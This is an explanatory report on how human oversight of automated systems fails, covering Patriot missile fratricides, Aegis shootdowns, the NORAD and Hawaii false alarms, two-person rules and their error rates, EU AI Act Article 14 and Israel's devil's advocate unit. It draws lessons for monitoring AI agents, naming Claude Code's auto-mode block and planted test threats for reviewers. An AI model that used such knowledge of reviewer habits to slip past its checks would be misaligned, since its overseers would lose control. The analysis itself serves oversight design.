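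The inquiry's summary states that the crew launched the missile but does not specify the system's mode. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified target, so requiring approval was evidently not enough to prevent such errors.

### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had units leave the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer then could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This gave crews time to check the target again while keeping some of the speed of automatic mode.

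On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order amounted to an order to fire. The Patriot missile's seeker searched for a target and found the F-18, which happened to be there.

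The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command, in which two batteries and the headquarters each mistook the plane itself for a missile, and the headquarters ordered two missiles launched. Hawley's account deserves weight because he reviewed the shootdowns for the Army in 2004, but what the director meant by the order is harder to establish than its effect.

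Central Command also found that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The second report may have been weaker confirmation than it seemed, because if interference caused the false track, it could have affected two similar radars in the same way.

According to Hawley, the standby measure was flawed because it combined preparing to fire with approving the shot. A crew can ordinarily ready a weapon and then decide not to use it, but with the computer in automatic mode, readying a launcher removed the last obstacle to a launch. The director had to remember this during an apparent attack, and nothing in the wording of the order indicated it.

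| Arrangement | What leads to a launch | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | An operator authorises the engagement | No launch |
| Automatic, launchers ready | The computer decides to engage | Launch |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | Someone readies a launcher while the computer has a target | No launch |
| Weapon Safe, added later | An operator consents to engaging the target | No launch |

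Standby made inaction safe, but the crew ended the delay with a command about the launcher, although they needed to decide about the target. The Army later replaced the practice with a control called Weapon Safe, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. Claude Code's auto mode similarly requires a user who wants to lift a block to name the dangerous action.

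The director could still have aborted the missile after launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so, because it believed there was enough evidence at the time. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then took away their authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to request permission and get an answer, so Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war. The restriction prevented further mistaken launches but would probably have let some real missiles through if any more had come, which they did not. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

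### Why trust seemed reasonable

Crews had good reasons to trust the computer. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days of war, while only nine enemy ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. The board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

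*Patriot Wars* describes all 11 engagements by US units as ballistic-missile engagements, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The 2007 count fits the inquiries better, since the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, not a ballistic missile.

Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, yet two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. A crew deciding whether to fire needed to know how often the system was wrong when it proposed to fire, which was far more often than an operator might conclude after watching it handle friendly aircraft correctly for weeks. The 18% is uncertain because there were so few engagements, and it leaves out any false targets that crews rejected.

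Real missiles were also too rare to keep crews alert or in practice. The US had up to 40 Patriot units in the war, so at this rate each would have engaged a ballistic missile about once every four months. Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defence branch, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

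The Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft, and it wanted operators to have more control. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon chief weapons tester, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more control without adding much time. Hawley agrees that automatic mode was the wrong choice in 2003, but accepts that people could be overwhelmed if they had to approve every shot against a large salvo.

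### What changed after 2003

In 2004, Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. Its team placed more blame on the people who had designed the system and trained the crews than on the crews themselves. Earlier tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training and procedures did not cover this. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators without checking whether people could do it.

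The team mainly recommended that the Army redesign the automation so that operators really controlled firing decisions, and that it reconsider how much expertise a crew needed.

The Army made more progress on the first. Besides adding Weapon Safe, it changed the chain of command to increase oversight of firing decisions. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* also lists satellite radio links to higher headquarters and software that identifies aircraft better. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked information from outside the battery, a problem that the radio links address and that more vigilance could not have solved. There seem to be no public figures on how often crews using Weapon Safe approve or refuse mistaken engagements.

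Training changed less. Instructors added scenarios like the 2003 shootdowns and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Units could also buy extra training equipment. The laboratory and the Air Defense School tested a course based on deliberate practice, in which experts coached participants from a working Patriot unit through demanding problems. The results were positive, but the Army did not restructure its training around the method, and by 2017 it had not made training substantially longer.

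Certification was part of the original problem. Before 2003, training focused on getting crews certified to join their unit's duty roster, and the Army judged them largely on whether they carried out set procedures correctly. Hawley mentions no new certification standard that would test crews' judgment, and describes the training changes mostly as additions to the old curriculum.

The Army developed new software largely to correct problems from 2003. The software gave operators more control, but the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, found in 2007 that it had also increased the workload of some operators and required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

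The weakness persisted for at least a decade. After a test that ended in January 2013, DOT&E reported that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements. In 2014, it added that there was no money to fix this and that managers had accepted the risk to the next operational test. In that test, Patriot hit all five targets, but DOT&E again called the training inadequate in its 2017 assessment. This result shows that the system can destroy missiles, but it is little evidence that the crew would avoid firing on a friendly aircraft.

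### Drills, turnover and expertise

The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills". Crews learned to fight an air battle much as they learned to set up the equipment, by repeating a fixed routine. When every target labelled as a missile in a drill really is one, the crew practises approving the computer's proposals. The British inquiry likewise found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trained to recognise threats in general, with little attention to false alarms.

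Patriot crews therefore need practice with friendly aircraft that the computer has labelled as threats, unlike the screeners, who practise on projected threats. The Defense Science Board recommended training crews with confusing scenarios and events they had not been briefed on. Trainers would have to keep changing the scenarios, or crews could learn to recognise them without getting better at judging unfamiliar cases. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

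Army personnel practices also make expertise hard to build. Hawley found that crews need several years of full-time work just to become competent, but the Army often moves them before then. If operators need three years to become proficient, arrive at a steady rate and stay for four years, only about a quarter are proficient at any time. None would become proficient if they stayed for only two years. Extra training can shorten the learning period, but the Army loses the benefit each time it moves a trained operator to another job. Rotation within a shift, as at airport X-ray machines, avoids this loss because the same people come back.

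The 2013 test shows how quickly a unit can lose expertise. Before it began, the Army transferred many of the experienced operators to units that were about to deploy. DOT&E said this worsened the training problem and left many inexperienced users in the test. The results may therefore understate what a more typical crew could do, although DOT&E had also found training inadequate in the two previous tests.

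The Army has since tried to help newer crews learn judgment sooner. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course in decision-making and problem-solving for less experienced operators. But Hawley doubts that training alone can make people reliable supervisors of a system like Patriot. Even an expert has to stay alert through long quiet periods and then understand the situation within seconds.

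### How the Navy uses Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, can also fire without human approval. Kahn and colleagues found that Aegis and Patriot had similar capabilities but that the Navy put more weight on human judgment. Several trained officers and sailors help identify a target, and can do so manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode.

Aegis also lets crews automate some steps without automating others. They can switch on separate rules to query the identity of aircraft in a chosen area, assign identities or remove clutter from the display. Another rule only recommends targets, and another allows Aegis to fire at threats that meet set criteria. This gives crews more of the leverage points that Hawley found lacking in Patriot's automatic mode.

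The Navy's approach might still not have saved the Tornado. A 1991 training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warned sailors that identification equipment could fail and told them to send aircraft to investigate. But if time was short and the contact did not reply correctly, they were to assume it was an enemy. The Patriot crew was in much the same position, with about a minute to decide about an aircraft that had not replied.

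Human judgment can also be worse than the machine's. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian ships, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. More scepticism towards the computer would not have helped, because the crew needed to believe its display.

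In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea after someone mistook friendly aircraft for an anti-ship missile. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy's investigation found that the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. A missile also narrowly missed a second F/A-18, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

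The carrier group had entered the Red Sea only a week earlier, and had just faced a volley of drones and missiles that came sooner than expected. There have been too few shootdowns, and conditions at sea and on land differ too much, to tell whether the Navy's approach is safer overall. But the Gettysburg case is further evidence that crews may fail to use their power to stop an engagement when they are under attack.

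## The false missile alarms of 1979 and 2018 and the two-person rule

A false radar track led a Patriot unit to fire on an F-18 in 2003. Exercise material has also caused false alarms, at the US-Canadian air defence command NORAD in 1979 and at Hawaii's emergency management agency in 2018. NORAD was testing software and Hawaii was training staff. Planting test threats to check whether reviewers are paying attention is a different practice, but it carries the same risk because a reviewer may act on a planted threat as if it were real.

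### Simulated missiles on live displays

NORAD combined satellite and radar data at its headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. It sent warnings to other command posts, including the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. According to the U.S. Space Force, a software test in November 1979 was meant to simulate a world war on an off-line backup system. On 9 November, the live displays showed the simulated attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way.

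*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of declassified White House memos, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the alarm to President Carter. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the alarm was false, and began the procedures for a mass raid. Within a minute, officials at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed signs that did not fit a real attack. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which concluded less than six minutes after the first alarm that there was no attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

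According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Kimball (2019), however, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown was closer to the event, but he was also defending the system. In 1985, GAO, Congress's auditor, said that US forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during the false warnings of this period.

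The most famous story about the 1979 alarm may be about a different night. In the story, a military assistant woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. and later reported 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the assistant called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980.

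The other warning systems were a good check because they did not depend on the computer that had gone wrong. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, while radars tracked the missile itself. The satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four major command posts, so SAC and the Pentagon did not have to rely on NORAD's analysis. By contrast, two Patriot radars could both have reported a missile that did not exist because of the same interference.

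The staff also had plenty of practice rejecting false signs of attack. Between January 1979 and June 1980, they held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, about one every four days. Hart and Goldwater count only four threat assessment conferences in that time, and no alarm had ever reached the final level, which would have brought in the president. But frequent false alarms can teach people to dismiss a real one. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that the "complacency" about handling false alarms disturbed him.

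Nobody established exactly how the test data reached the live displays. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later conceded that the precise failure could not be reproduced. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. After the alarm, it acquired an off-site test facility for $16 million. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO expected the facility to prevent a repeat.

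In June 1980, before the facility opened, a different kind of test message caused another alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message used the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD could not see what it was sending. NORAD later removed the missile numbers from the test message, and SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

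### Hawaii's alert of 13 January 2018

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, describes what happened when a missile drill went wrong. Hawaii's emergency agency had been rehearsing for a ballistic missile attack for months, often without telling the warning officers in advance. Normally in a drill, a caller posing as US Pacific Command phoned in a warning, and an officer sent a test message that was supposed to go no further than a federal gateway.

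| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 a.m. | A supervisor phones the three officers on duty and plays a recording |
| 8:07 | One officer sends a live missile alert to the whole state |
| 8:08 | The same officer's mobile phone sounds the alert |
| 8:10 | The agency's director tells Pacific Command that there is no missile |
| 8:12 | The agency stops retransmission, which does not send an all-clear |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
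| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction to phones and broadcasters |

The night supervisor chose the shift change for the drill because it would be a difficult time to respond. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing officers, so was not there to supervise the incoming ones. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it departed from the drill's script and included the sentence "This is not a drill." The officer at the terminal reported hearing that sentence but not the word "exercise". The others understood that it was an exercise.

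The officer chose the live alert from a menu that mixed live and test templates. The software then asked, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The prompt used the same words for tests and did not repeat the text of the alert. After many drills, clicking "yes" may have become a habit. But a clearer prompt might not have helped, because the officer apparently meant to send a live alert. The FCC's investigators could not interview the officer, but their final report accepted that the officer had believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

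Nobody could recall the alert once it was out. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC that phone companies and broadcasters have no discretion to question an alert. A state inquiry found that the officer "just sat there and didn't respond" when told to cancel the Hawaii alert, and another employee had to take over, according to DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii*. The agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert, and phones received the correction 38 minutes after the alert. The Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018) estimates that a North Korean missile would reach Hawaii in about 20 minutes. The false alert did not mislead the military, because Pacific Command already knew that there had been no launch.

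### Four conditions for a safe test threat

A test threat can be dangerous even when the reviewer correctly raises the alarm, because the alarm could set off a real response. To prevent this, the test threat needs a marker that the system can read and the reviewer cannot, so that the system can hold back the response without revealing the test to the reviewer. Once the reviewer has responded, the system should immediately disclose the test, before anyone else acts on the alarm. The reviewer must then check the real item again, because a real threat may also be present.

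Unlike the two false alarms, TIP meets these conditions if staff follow the procedure, because the software tracks what it has projected and removes the artificial item before the screener clears the bag.

| Condition | NORAD, 1979 | Hawaii, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from live action | Missing: test data reached live displays, and aircraft took off | Missing: tests and live alerts shared a login and a menu |
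| Marker that only the system can read | Missing: the displays presented the data as real | Reversed: people could hear "exercise", but the software could not |
| Immediate disclosure | Missing: staff had to work it out, which took six to eight minutes | Missing: a phone revealed the mistake after a minute, and the public waited 13 |
| Second look at the real item | Present: staff checked the satellites and radars | Missing: the officer could send the alert without any further check |

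The second look matters most if a real attack comes during a test. Hart and Goldwater found that some confusion persisted in June 1980 even after the command posts had decided the data were wrong. They asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed such data.

The FCC's recommendations for Hawaii differ from these conditions only in that officers would know they were in a test. The FCC wanted agencies to run drills in a closed environment and label test messages clearly. It also advised limiting employees' ability to create and change drill messages, according to Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018). Labelled drills are sensible for training, because an officer can practise the steps without being fooled, but they would not show whether the officer notices an unexpected threat.

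If a fault attached a hidden marker to a real missile warning, the system would hold back a real alert. At an airport, the second look at the bag gives the screener another chance to find a bomb, but a missile warning leaves little time for a second check. Visible drills on separate equipment are probably better where real alarms are very rare and very urgent.

### How a two-person rule is meant to work

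Hawaii now requires two qualified warning officers to sign in and validate every alert and every test. McGinnis argued that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the false alert, because only one officer believed the threat was real. This is probably right, since two colleagues on duty had heard the same recording and understood it correctly.

Hawaii's two-person rule requires both people to agree before the system acts. Other organisations let either person raise the alarm, so that the second can catch what the first missed. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but misses more threats, while letting either person raise the alarm has the opposite effect. Suppose each reviewer independently misses 20% of threats and wrongly raises the alarm for 5% of harmless items. If both had to agree, they would miss 36% of threats and raise false alarms for 0.25% of harmless items, compared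 with 4% and 9.75% if either could raise the alarm.

| Arrangement | Threats missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% |
| Either can raise the alarm, independent judgments | 4% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree to raise it, independent judgments | 36% | 0.25% |
| Second reviewer copies the first | 20% | 5% |

If either reviewer can raise the alarm, a threat gets through only when both miss it. If each has a 20% chance of missing a threat and they judge independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the second copies the first, the chance remains 20%, even though the log contains two approvals.

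Partial copying removes much of the benefit. If the second reviewer copies the first on a share *c* of the items and judges the rest independently, the pair misses

*c* × 20% + (1 − *c*) × 4%

If two reviewers each miss 20% of threats and one copies the other on half the items, the pair misses 12% of threats. If one copies the other on 90% of the items, the pair misses 18.4%. The reviewers may also put in less effort because each relies on the other. If each one's miss rate rose from 20% to 45%, the pair would miss about 20% of threats (0.45 × 0.45) even without copying, about the same as one careful reviewer.

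Two people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. Suppose half the threats are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 35%. Each reviewer misses 20% overall, but both miss the same threat 6.25% of the time, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent, because both are more likely to miss the hard threats.

Hawaii's rule makes a false alert much less likely, but it also makes a real one more likely to fail or arrive late. The state expects to have 12 to 15 minutes to warn the public of a missile. A second officer who takes half a minute would use 3% to 4% of that time, which seems acceptable as long as a second officer is always available. The rule also covers tests, so officers will know the procedure, but nearly everything the second officer approves will be a test. Approving could therefore become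 as habitual as clicking "yes" was under the old procedure.

### Whether second checkers are independent

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, tested whether a second person protects against a machine's mistakes. On a simulated flight task with automated aids, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid failed to report, and to follow its wrong instructions when other instruments contradicted it. Training about automation bias reduced the second kind of error but not the first. The participants were students, so the result may not fully apply to experienced crews, but it shows that two people watching the same aid can both miss its mistakes.

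Hospitals have used double-checking for decades, usually by having a second nurse check a drug before the first one gives it. *Double Checking the Administration of Medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) found too little evidence to say whether this works. One trial in the review found that double-checking reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses. This 29% reduction is far below the 80% that an independent second checker with a 20% miss rate would achieve. *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and also found insufficient evidence that two checkers were better than one.

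One reason may be that the second check is rarely independent. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, observed nurses at a children's hospital in Australia. The nurses double-checked independently for only about 1% of the doses that required a double-check. In more than nine in ten cases, the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the check, or they checked together. These checks were not associated with significantly fewer errors than a single check. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well independent double-checking would work, but it shows that requiring a second person does not ensure an independent judgment.

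An organisation can encourage independence by having the second person record a decision before seeing the first person's, preferably based on a different source of information. In Hawaii, the second officer could phone Pacific Command back instead of relying on the same recording. The NORAD staff had a better check in 1979, because they could compare the faulty display with data from the satellites and radars.

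### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias and includes a two-person rule. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be enabled to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias can persist despite training, so awareness alone is a weak safeguard. The power to override a system also helps little if the person who holds it sees no reason to use it.

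The two-person rule applies to remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Even if they work separately, both may make the same mistake, because software that searches for similar faces tends to propose the false matches most likely to fool people.

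The word "separately" helps, but the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, suggest that automatically logging the two verifications could be enough. A log can show that two people approved a match, but not that both examined it.

The law also exempts systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person requirement if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Agencies in these fields are among the most likely users of remote biometric identification, so the exception could remove the second check from many of the decisions with the most serious consequences. The other duties in Article 14 would still apply.

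None of these duties is in force yet. They were due to apply to biometric systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for biometrics and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

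## The devil's advocate unit in Israeli military intelligence

Israeli military intelligence keeps a department whose job is to argue against the service's own analysts, which goes further than the usual second check of the same item. It is probably the best-known case of mandated dissent. In September 2023, the department's head reportedly warned four times that Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, would soon start a confrontation with Israel, and Hamas attacked on 7 October.

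The department reviews people's assessments, not the output of machines, so its experience only partly applies to a missile crew or the user of an AI agent. There is a definite answer to whether a bag contains a bomb, whereas an assessment such as "Hamas wants quiet" can go untested for years. But a leader who accepts the official view without examining it is rubber-stamping much like an operator who accepts a computer's classification. The Israeli case also shows how an organisation treats someone whose job is to object.

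### Where the unit sits and what it may do

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli analysts had seen the preparations but assumed that neither country would go to war without hope of winning. According to *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025), the Agranat Commission investigated the failure and put much of the blame on the dominance of the Military Intelligence Directorate (Aman). The commission wanted other bodies to produce competing assessments, but most of its recommendations did not last.

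The devil's advocate department was set up after the 1973 Yom Kippur War and has lasted. Its nickname is Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase for the opposite view. It belongs to Aman, the military intelligence directorate whose dominance worried the Agranat Commission.

Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, describes the devil's advocate unit as staffed by experienced officers whom the analysts respect. These officers criticise the analysts' reports and write papers that argue for different conclusions. Their memos go directly to the director of Aman and to all major decision-makers, so the analysts' superiors cannot easily hold the memos back. Individual analysts can also write a "different opinion" memo against their department's conclusion, but they seldom do. Kuperwasser suggests this may be because the official assessment already includes their views.

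A zombie film popularised the idea that whenever nine Israeli advisers agree, a tenth must disagree. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023), in *פרקליט השטן* (*The Devil's Advocate*), a Hebrew history of the devil's advocate department, treat this rule as fictional, although they think a "tenth man" could be useful. The real department has some choice about what to challenge. It responds to analysts' reports and also writes papers on sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment considers unlikely. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the book from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes a dilemma in this choice, since analysts may think the department is superficial if it covers everything and too narrow if it specialises.

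The choice also affects how much an objection should count. Suppose that 5 of every 100 assessments are badly wrong.

| What the department objects to | Objections | Objections to wrong assessments | Share of objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every assessment | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 80% of wrong assessments and 20% of sound ones | 23 | 4 | 17% |

If the department objects to everything, an objection gives the reader no new information, because the chance that the assessment is wrong stays at 5%. A selective department is still mistaken in about five of every six objections, but the assessments it objects to are more than three times as likely to be wrong as the average assessment. Leaders who judged the department only by how often it was right might stop listening to it even though it was doing its job well.

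Sternberg and colleagues question whether the department should be judged by counting its right and wrong calls. According to INSS, they conclude that it succeeds if it creates competition over how to interpret the evidence. This is a sensible aim for daily work but a weak test of a safeguard against surprise attack, because analysts can debate an assessment thoroughly and still keep the wrong one.

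### The record before 2023

In July 2006, during a war with Hezbollah, a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel off Lebanon and killed four people. The crew had not activated the ship's anti-missile system because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had anti-ship missiles. The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* reports that the devil's advocate had disagreed, arguing that intelligence reports showed Hezbollah had Iranian ones.

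The blog lists this as a case in which the department had an impact. The case shows that the department could be right when the specialists were wrong, but the impact is hard to see, because the ship sailed with its defences off. The dissent either did not reach the people who could have had the defences turned on or did not persuade them.

Other evidence is mixed. Kuperwasser writes that Aman gave "strong consideration" to the department's conclusions. He headed Aman's research division for five years until June 2006, so he was well placed to know, but he was also describing how well his own division took criticism. The Leiden blog argues that analysts have to defend their reasoning more carefully because they expect a challenge. Neither source reports how many assessments changed. The Arab Spring still surprised Israeli intelligence more than 35 years after the department began its work.

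Sternberg and colleagues acknowledge that many people, including heads of intelligence research, doubt the department's value. Its constant criticism can also damage relations with analysts, who may then exclude it from their discussions. Sternberg and colleagues recommend more dialogue so that analysts do not take the criticism personally. They also find that the department works better when the director of Aman trusts its head. Its influence therefore depends on the person who runs the organisation it criticises. Attempts to establish similar units in Mossad and Shin Bet, Israel's other two main intelligence services, largely failed.

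### Four warnings in September 2023

The public evidence for the 2023 warnings comes from the officer who gave them. He described them in a letter dated 3 December, after the attack, and Israel's Channel 12 reported on the letter. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he circulated notes on 21 and 26 September to "all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon". He made the same argument at an annual strategy meeting on 26 September and at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence the next day.

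The official view was that Israel had deterred Hamas and that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery.

He was right about the main point and challenged the assumption that mattered most. But his reported argument concerned Hamas's motives and did not include a date, place or method, and a "confrontation" could have meant another round of rocket fire. The first note also came only 16 days before the attack, which left little time to overturn a belief that Israel's leaders had held for years.

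Other parts of Aman had more specific evidence. The army had obtained a Hamas plan for invading southern Israel, code-named Jericho Wall, more than a year before the attack. In July 2023, a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that a recent Hamas exercise closely followed the plan. Her superiors reportedly dismissed the scenario as imaginary, although the army's Gaza Division later warned in a document of a large invasion with up to 250 hostages. Amos Malka, a former head of Aman, has argued that these warnings never reached the top of Aman or the government.

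If both accounts are right, the devil's advocate gave the country's leaders only a general argument, and the non-commissioned officer who had the details could not get them to the top. A devil's advocate department with full access to raw intelligence might have given the leaders those details.

### What the inquiries found

In February 2025, the army published parts of its inquiries. According to Roll, the inquiries found that Aman's officers misread signs of an attack because they believed Israel had deterred Hamas and that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet. Contradictory information was available, but officers did not use it to question those beliefs. Israel's political leaders shared these mistaken beliefs and were partly their source.

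The inquiry into the final night describes the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, intelligence officials received at least five unusual signs, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza and suspicious movements by Hamas's rocket units. Officials found a plausible explanation for each, usually that something similar had happened before. They did not assess all the signs together in a structured way, and some commanders saw only part of the information.

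As with security alerts, signs that look harmless one at a time can mean much more together. Suppose an attack comes on one night in 1,000, and each sign is three times as likely on the eve of an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign raises the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 0.3%, so dismissing it is reasonable. Five independent signs multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, raising the chance to about 20%. If one harmless cause, such as an exercise, could have produced all five, they would count for much less. Someone had to decide whether an attack or a harmless cause was more likely, but the investigators found that nobody treated the signs as an urgent event.

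They also found that the army could have raised its readiness without exposing its intelligence sources. Three generals conducted most of the night's assessments, and none of them represented the devil's advocate department. A department that works by writing papers is in any case poorly suited to a decision that commanders must make in a few hours.

*October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026) reports newly cleared findings that anti-tank units also moved that night and that Hamas's military chief, Mohammed Deif, entered an emergency shelter. In September 2026, the army dismissed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary" and disregarded reports from soldiers who watched the border (Swan, 2026, *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*). *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (Israel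 National News, 2026) reports that he has objected to the army blaming him personally.

### Why the warnings had so little effect

No public account describes how each recipient reacted to the devil's advocate's notes. Comparing his warnings with others from the same year is one way to test the possible explanations. If his official role was the problem, warnings from people without that role should have had more effect.

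| Who gave the warning | Content | Reported response |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the devil's advocate department | Hamas would soon start a confrontation | The official view did not change |
| Non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 | A Hamas exercise matched its invasion plan | Superiors dismissed the scenario |
| Intelligence officer of Southern Command | Unit 8200 was collecting too little on Gaza | The gaps remained |
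| Soldiers watching the border | Hamas was rehearsing attacks and planting explosives | A senior officer allegedly disregarded them |

Readers may have discounted the notes because a devil's advocate is supposed to disagree. This probably happens to some extent, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the other people listed in the table had no duty to disagree and their warnings failed too.

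The department could send its views to anyone but could not order more surveillance or raise the alert level. More authority might have helped, but high rank alone was not enough for other officials. The intelligence officer of Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Gaza, asked for more intelligence collection in May 2023 but did not get it. In 1973, the government did not act on a correct warning from the head of Mossad.

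**Lack of detail.** This explanation fits the devil's advocate's notes best. A commander can't keep every unit on alert indefinitely just because Hamas might do something soon. But the notes gave leaders a reason to recheck the belief that Hamas was deterred and to collect more intelligence on Gaza. The more detailed warnings also failed, so detail might not have been enough.

Kuperwasser describes who receives the department's memos but mentions no obligation to reply, so a recipient could leave a memo unanswered without explaining why. A required reply might have exposed how weak the evidence for deterrence was, or it might have repeated the official view in a few lines.

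In all these cases, people believed that Hamas did not want a war. They could find a different fault with each warning, whether it was too vague, too alarming or from someone too junior. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, sees in the 2023 failure the same groupthink and contempt for the enemy as in 1973, even though Israel had studied the 1973 failure for decades.

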